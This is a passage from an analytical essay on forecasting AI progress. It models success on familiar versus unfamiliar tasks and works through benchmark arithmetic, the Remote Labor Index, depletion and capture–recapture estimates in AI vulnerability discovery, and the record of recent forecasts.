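| A problem that some combination of known methods solves | Probably true | Unproven | Doubtful |

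If "variant" is meant narrowly, models have already gone beyond variants, for example by using distant mathematics to disprove Erdős's conjecture. If it is meant broadly, most human research also consists of variants, so being limited to them would not restrict models much. The argument seems convincing when people use the broad meaning in premise 1 and switch to the narrow one in premise 3.

A more modest version of the argument holds up. Models have had most of their clear successes on problems that someone had already stated precisely and where wrong answers were easy to detect. Those successes are weak evidence of how models would do when the researcher must choose the question, collect new data, or judge a theory before any test can settle it. Models do seem worse at that kind of work. Mythos 5 found far fewer logic bugs when it had to work out for itself which rule had been broken,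 and agents fell well short of the human technique in Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

This modest version predicts that models will do worse, relative to skilled people, as tasks require them to define more of the question and check more of their own work. It doesn't depend on whether models match patterns, and it doesn't imply a permanent limit. Researchers could test the prediction by giving people and models the same problem in several forms, from a precise statement with an automatic checker to a vague request without one. If models did no worse relative to people on the vaguer forms than on the precise one, even this version would be wrong.

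## How forecasts change when familiar and unfamiliar tasks are separated

A benchmark score blends a model's success on familiar tasks with its success on unfamiliar ones. If *v* is the share of tasks that are familiar, the expected score is

*v* × *p*(familiar) + (1 − *v*) × *p*(unfamiliar),

where each *p* is the model's chance of success on that kind of task. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of familiar tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones. On a benchmark with *v* = 0.9 it scores 87.5%. In a job with *v* = 0.5 it gets 57.5% of tasks right, although nothing about the model has changed.

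The difference is larger for long projects. If a project has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being familiar, and every step must succeed, the model finishes 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%, of such projects. It would finish 60% if every step were familiar. If each project instead had exactly one unfamiliar step, it would finish 0.95⁹ × 0.2, or about 13%.

The 26% is higher than 13% because about a third of the projects have no unfamiliar step, and those make up roughly four fifths of the successes. Someone who looked only at finished projects would conclude that the model did mostly familiar work, even though most of the projects it attempted had an unfamiliar step.

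A benchmark made up mostly of familiar tasks also shows little of a model's progress on unfamiliar ones. If the model's success rate on unfamiliar tasks doubled to 40%, its benchmark score would rise by two points, to 89.5%, while its score in the job would rise by ten points.

A forecaster who knows *v* for two tests can use their scores to calculate the success rates on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In this example, the scores differ by 30 points and the familiar shares by 0.4, so the two success rates must differ by 30/0.4, or 75 points. But small errors in *v* can change the estimates a lot. If the job's true *v* were 0.4, the same scores would imply 33.5% success on unfamiliar tasks. If it were 0.6, they would imply a success rate below zero, which is impossible.

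The value of *v* also depends on what counts as familiar. For software flaws, it is much higher if "familiar" means belonging to a known class than if it means having a close predecessor. Either definition can work if the forecaster uses it for both *v* and the success rates.

### A ceiling or a lag

Two hypotheses both imply that models currently do badly on unfamiliar tasks, but they lead to different forecasts. If there is a ceiling, success on unfamiliar tasks stays low while success on familiar ones approaches 100%. If there is only a lag, success on unfamiliar tasks rises later.

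| | Now | Later, with a ceiling | Later, after a lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Benchmark, *v* = 0.9 | 87.5% | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| Job, *v* = 0.5 | 57.5% | 59.5% | 89.5% |
| Ten-step project, *v* = 0.9 | 26% | 39% | 75% |

The later figures are invented, but they illustrate why job performance would be a better test of the hypotheses than the benchmark. The hypotheses' predictions differ by 30 points on the job but only six on the benchmark.

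The best data would come from giving each new generation of models a fresh set of unfamiliar tasks, because companies can train on old ones. Skilled people should attempt the tasks too, so that researchers can tell whether one set is harder than another. Researchers need about 80 tasks in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%, but Epoch AI's test on its own work had 11.

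A company might collect thousands of examples of an unfamiliar task and train a model on them. This would raise *v* without improving the model's success on tasks that remained unfamiliar. In a job that stays the same from year to year, unfamiliar tasks would therefore only delay the model's progress. Collecting examples helps less in research, where the tasks keep changing.

Some evidence fits a lag. Between September 2025 and November 2026, the number of logic bugs that Anthropic's models found without hints rose from one to 15 out of 21. First Proof uses new problems in each batch, which is the right design. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch. OpenAI had estimated that its model solved at least five in the first batch. With so few problems, that difference could easily be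 due to chance.

Models seem to do worse on tasks that depend on judgement. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an update called *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes METR's "time horizon", which measures a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original version of this measure doubled every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

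A single round of results like this fits either hypothesis. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would be eight times as long after a year. If models still couldn't design a useful evaluation by then, the case for a ceiling would be much stronger.

Disagreement about units makes the timing harder to forecast. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI capability, unlike the Celsius scale, lack equal intervals, so claims that AI is "hitting the wall" have no proper scale. This is a serious problem for predicting when success on unfamiliar tasks will reach 80%, but a smaller one for detecting a lag, which requires only that success on comparable unfamiliar tasks goes up.

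How many months a lag lasts also depends on the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic that estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range about 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. A lag that would have lasted 12 months at the earlier pace would last six at twice that pace, and about four to nine across the estimated range.

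METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and found no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing, though Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. That doesn't rule out a ceiling. If familiar work takes up a share *v* of researchers' time and AI makes it *s* times faster, while unfamiliar work takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *v* + *v*/*s*).

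Even an infinitely fast AI could at most double the pace if *v* = 0.5, or multiply it by ten if *v* = 0.9. The pace could therefore double without any progress on unfamiliar tasks, as long as familiar work used to take up at least half the time.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete whole paid jobs. It uses 240 projects, mostly past freelance commissions, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a majority judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

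| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figure is from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so other strong models were well behind the leader.

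Not all of the increase is due to better models. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 or $150. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. Running an older model with the same tools and budget would show how much these changes contributed. Forecasts of what models can do should exclude that contribution, though forecasts of what customers can buy should include it.

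The index is only weak evidence about novelty. One client wants an existing engagement ring redrawn with a differently shaped stone, and a tree-care company needs a 60-second animated advertisement to match a voiceover. The agent can't have seen the answers, because the researchers keep nearly all the projects private, but any experienced freelancer would know how to do them. Most of these projects are probably new instances of known kinds, or new combinations of known skills.

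The failures in 2025 were also mostly mundane. Mazeika and colleagues found that 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality, with some submissions having more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. An agent can fix such problems by checking its work, without inventing anything.

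The rise to 41.3% is strong evidence against forecasts that models would do well on benchmarks but remain unable to complete real jobs. It is much weaker evidence about work in which people have to work out what they want as they go, because the researchers left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, and made sure each brief contained enough information to finish the job.

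The ten-step calculation assumes that every step carries a similar risk, so models should fail more often on longer projects. But the Center for AI Safety found that their success did not fall as human completion time rose. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at jobs that take people less time, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. How long a project takes a person seems to matter less than whether it includes something models are bad at. Forecasts that extend METR's time horizon from coding to all remote work are therefore unreliable.

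Forecasts based on the index can also depend heavily on the choice of scale. The automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year, which is about four doublings, but two more doublings would take it past 100%. Odds can keep growing without the rate passing 100%. The odds of success rose from about 0.026 to 0.70, a factor of 27, and another rise of that size would bring the automation rate to about 95%. That forecast is reasonable if the remaining projects are harder versions of those already solved, but far too high if 40% of them depend on something models can't learn to do.

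### Depletion

Depletion makes counts of discoveries harder to forecast than scores on a fixed test. Each discovery removes a problem from the pool, and the easiest problems usually go first, so the same effort yields fewer and fewer discoveries.

In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured depletion in fuzzing with random inputs, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer could find the same bugs again in half the time. But finding each additional new bug within 24 hours might require doubling the number of machines. "New" here means not yet found, so a new bug may belong to a known class or an unfamiliar one.

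Suppose, for example, that a program has six flaws, and random inputs trigger them at rates of one in 10, one in 100, and so on down to one in a million. A few thousand inputs will probably find the first three. Each remaining flaw takes about ten times as many inputs to find as the one before it.

Other fuzzing experiments show the same pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which the amount of code fuzzers reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time. On such a curve, the second day adds as much as the third and fourth days together.

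Returns should also diminish when a language model repeatedly searches the same code with the same prompt. But the model can read the code and target a weak point. Random images would rarely trigger the CGIF flaw, for example, whereas a model that understands the compression method can construct an image that does. A better model can have a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw that a fuzzer would find once in a million attempts. The exponential growth in the searching needed to find new flaws therefore probably applies to a particular model used in a particular way, and starts afresh with a better model.

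*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and that Mozilla later credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 bugs. If the first search had simply depleted the supply of bugs that models could find, the later count should have been lower. However, Mozilla had also built an elaborate system for running and checking the searches, which may have contributed to the increase. To test for depletion, researchers would need to run one model repeatedly, at the same cost each time, and count how many new confirmed flaws each run found.

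Depletion can also raise costs without slowing the flow of reports. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of a confirmed flaw as

(*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *s*),

where *G* is the cost of generating *N* reports, *V* is the cost of checking them, and *s* is the share that prove genuine. Suppose each report costs $10 to generate and $90 to check. If half are genuine, a confirmed flaw costs $200. If only one in ten is genuine, it costs $1,000, and cheaper models would hardly help, because most of the money goes on checking.

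The mix of remaining flaws changes too. Suppose a program has 900 familiar flaws and 100 unfamiliar ones, and a model finds 95% of the familiar flaws and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Once developers have fixed what it found, 45 familiar and 80 unfamiliar flaws remain, so the familiar share, *v*, has fallen from 0.9 to 0.36. A different model of equal ability would find about 47% of the remaining flaws, compared with 87.5% of the original set. Someone tracking success rates might think models had reached their limit, when the remaining flaws were just harder to find. New software tends to raise *v* again, because programmers keep adding familiar mistakes.

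### Estimating what remains

Biologists estimate how many frogs are in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many frogs in a second catch are marked. Aggarwal and Singh's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* describes how the security expert Dan Geer applied this method, called capture–recapture, to software.

Suppose one search finds 60 flaws and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The second search found a third of the flaws that the first had found. If it also found a third of all flaws, there are

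60 × 50 / 20 = 150

in total. The two searches found 90 different flaws between them, so about 60 remain.

Capture–recapture assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. When some flaws are harder to find, the estimate mostly counts the kinds that the searchers are good at finding. In the program with 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar flaws, two independent models that each find 95% of the familiar flaws and 20% of the unfamiliar ones would find 875 apiece, with about 816 in common. The formula would then give a total of 938, only about four more than the 934 the models had found between them. In fact, about 66 flaws would remain, nearly all of them unfamiliar.

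Real searches can overlap much less. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by Echo, a security vendor, in which Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 searched three widely used open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. All three models found only one issue in common. Two models found each of another 20, and only one model found each of the remaining 100.

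Mitchell doesn't give the overlap for each pair of models, but we can still roughly estimate the total number of issues. The models made 100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1 = 143 finds, with 20 + 3 = 23 overlaps across the three pairs. If each model made about 48 finds, adding up the pairs gives 3 × 48² / 23, or about 300 issues, of which about 180 remain undiscovered. If the models made 80, 40 and 23 finds instead, the total would be about 260.

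False reports would make these estimates too high, because two models are unlikely to make the same mistake. If 40 of the 100 issues that only one model found were false, the estimated total would drop to about 150, with roughly 70 left to find. Echo also has a commercial interest in concluding that customers need more than one model and help with validation. And two runs of the same model might overlap just as little, in which case the low overlap would be due more to chance than to differences between models.

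Even so, the test is good evidence that one model's search leaves many flaws for others to find. A forecaster who sees a model's discoveries tailing off should not conclude that the software is nearly free of flaws. The low overlap also doesn't show that the flaws were original, since models searching a large amount of software for familiar kinds of flaws would also find different ones.

Another method compares two successive searches of equal effort, with developers fixing the flaws from the first before the second begins. If the searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, the estimated original total is

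*n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂).

Aggarwal and Singh give the hypothetical example of an AI system that finds 800 flaws in one search and 720 in the next, which implies a total of 8,000. The estimate is very unstable when the two counts are this close. Finding 760 flaws in the second search would have doubled it to 16,000. The formula also fails if the searcher improves between searches. For example, the Firefox figures of 22 and 271 give a total of about minus two.

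### The forecasting record

Forecasters who expected models to struggle with harder or less familiar problems have recently done badly. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

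| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

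Todd had been more optimistic than most about both benchmarks. Forecasts were even further off for unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026.

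Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights", which is a discount for novelty. If another forecaster had applied no discount and said 50%, the event happening would make the case for that forecast about seven times stronger relative to the 7% forecast (0.50/0.07).

But the discount for novelty may be only part of the reason Todd's forecasts were too low. They were also far too low for FrontierMath, even though its problems have known answers. Todd attributes the early misses partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and partly to misjudging how quickly low scores can rise. Someone who underestimated the general pace would have underestimated progress on open problems even without discounting for novelty. The misses in mathematics and programming also aren't independent, since the same training improvements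 probably contributed to all of them.

Forecasts about slower effects held up better. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd's median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. So the record is a good reason to discount forecasts less for novelty when a computer or an expert can check the answer. It is a much weaker reason to do so for choosing research directions or judging unfinished ideas, because few of the forecasts Todd scored were about such work.

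### Rules for a forecaster

1. **Label the tasks first.** Two people should independently mark a sample of tasks as familiar or unfamiliar before seeing any scores. If their values of *v* are 0.6 and 0.8, the forecast should cover both.
2. **Look for the step that stops the project.** If a model never succeeds at one essential step, improving its success on the other nine from 95% to 99% changes nothing. It may still save a person most of the work.
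3. **Keep the ceiling and the lag apart.** Suppose they predict 58% and 78% success in a certain job next year. An average of 68% describes a result that neither hypothesis expects, so it is better to give both numbers and a probability for each.
4. **Decide in advance what would change the probabilities.** Suppose a ceiling predicts 20% success on 80 fresh tasks and a lag predicts 40%. If the model solves 28 of them, the odds shift towards a lag by a factor of about 85. If it solves 24, they hardly move.
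5. **Make conditional forecasts.** "If FrontierMath passes 90%, how likely is AI to solve a famous open problem within a year?" An error on this question reflects a mistake about novelty more than a mistake about the general pace.
6. **Divide discoveries by effort.** A company that finds twice as many flaws after spending ten times as much has not shown that its model improved. The forecaster needs the cost, the number of attempts and the share of reports that people confirmed.
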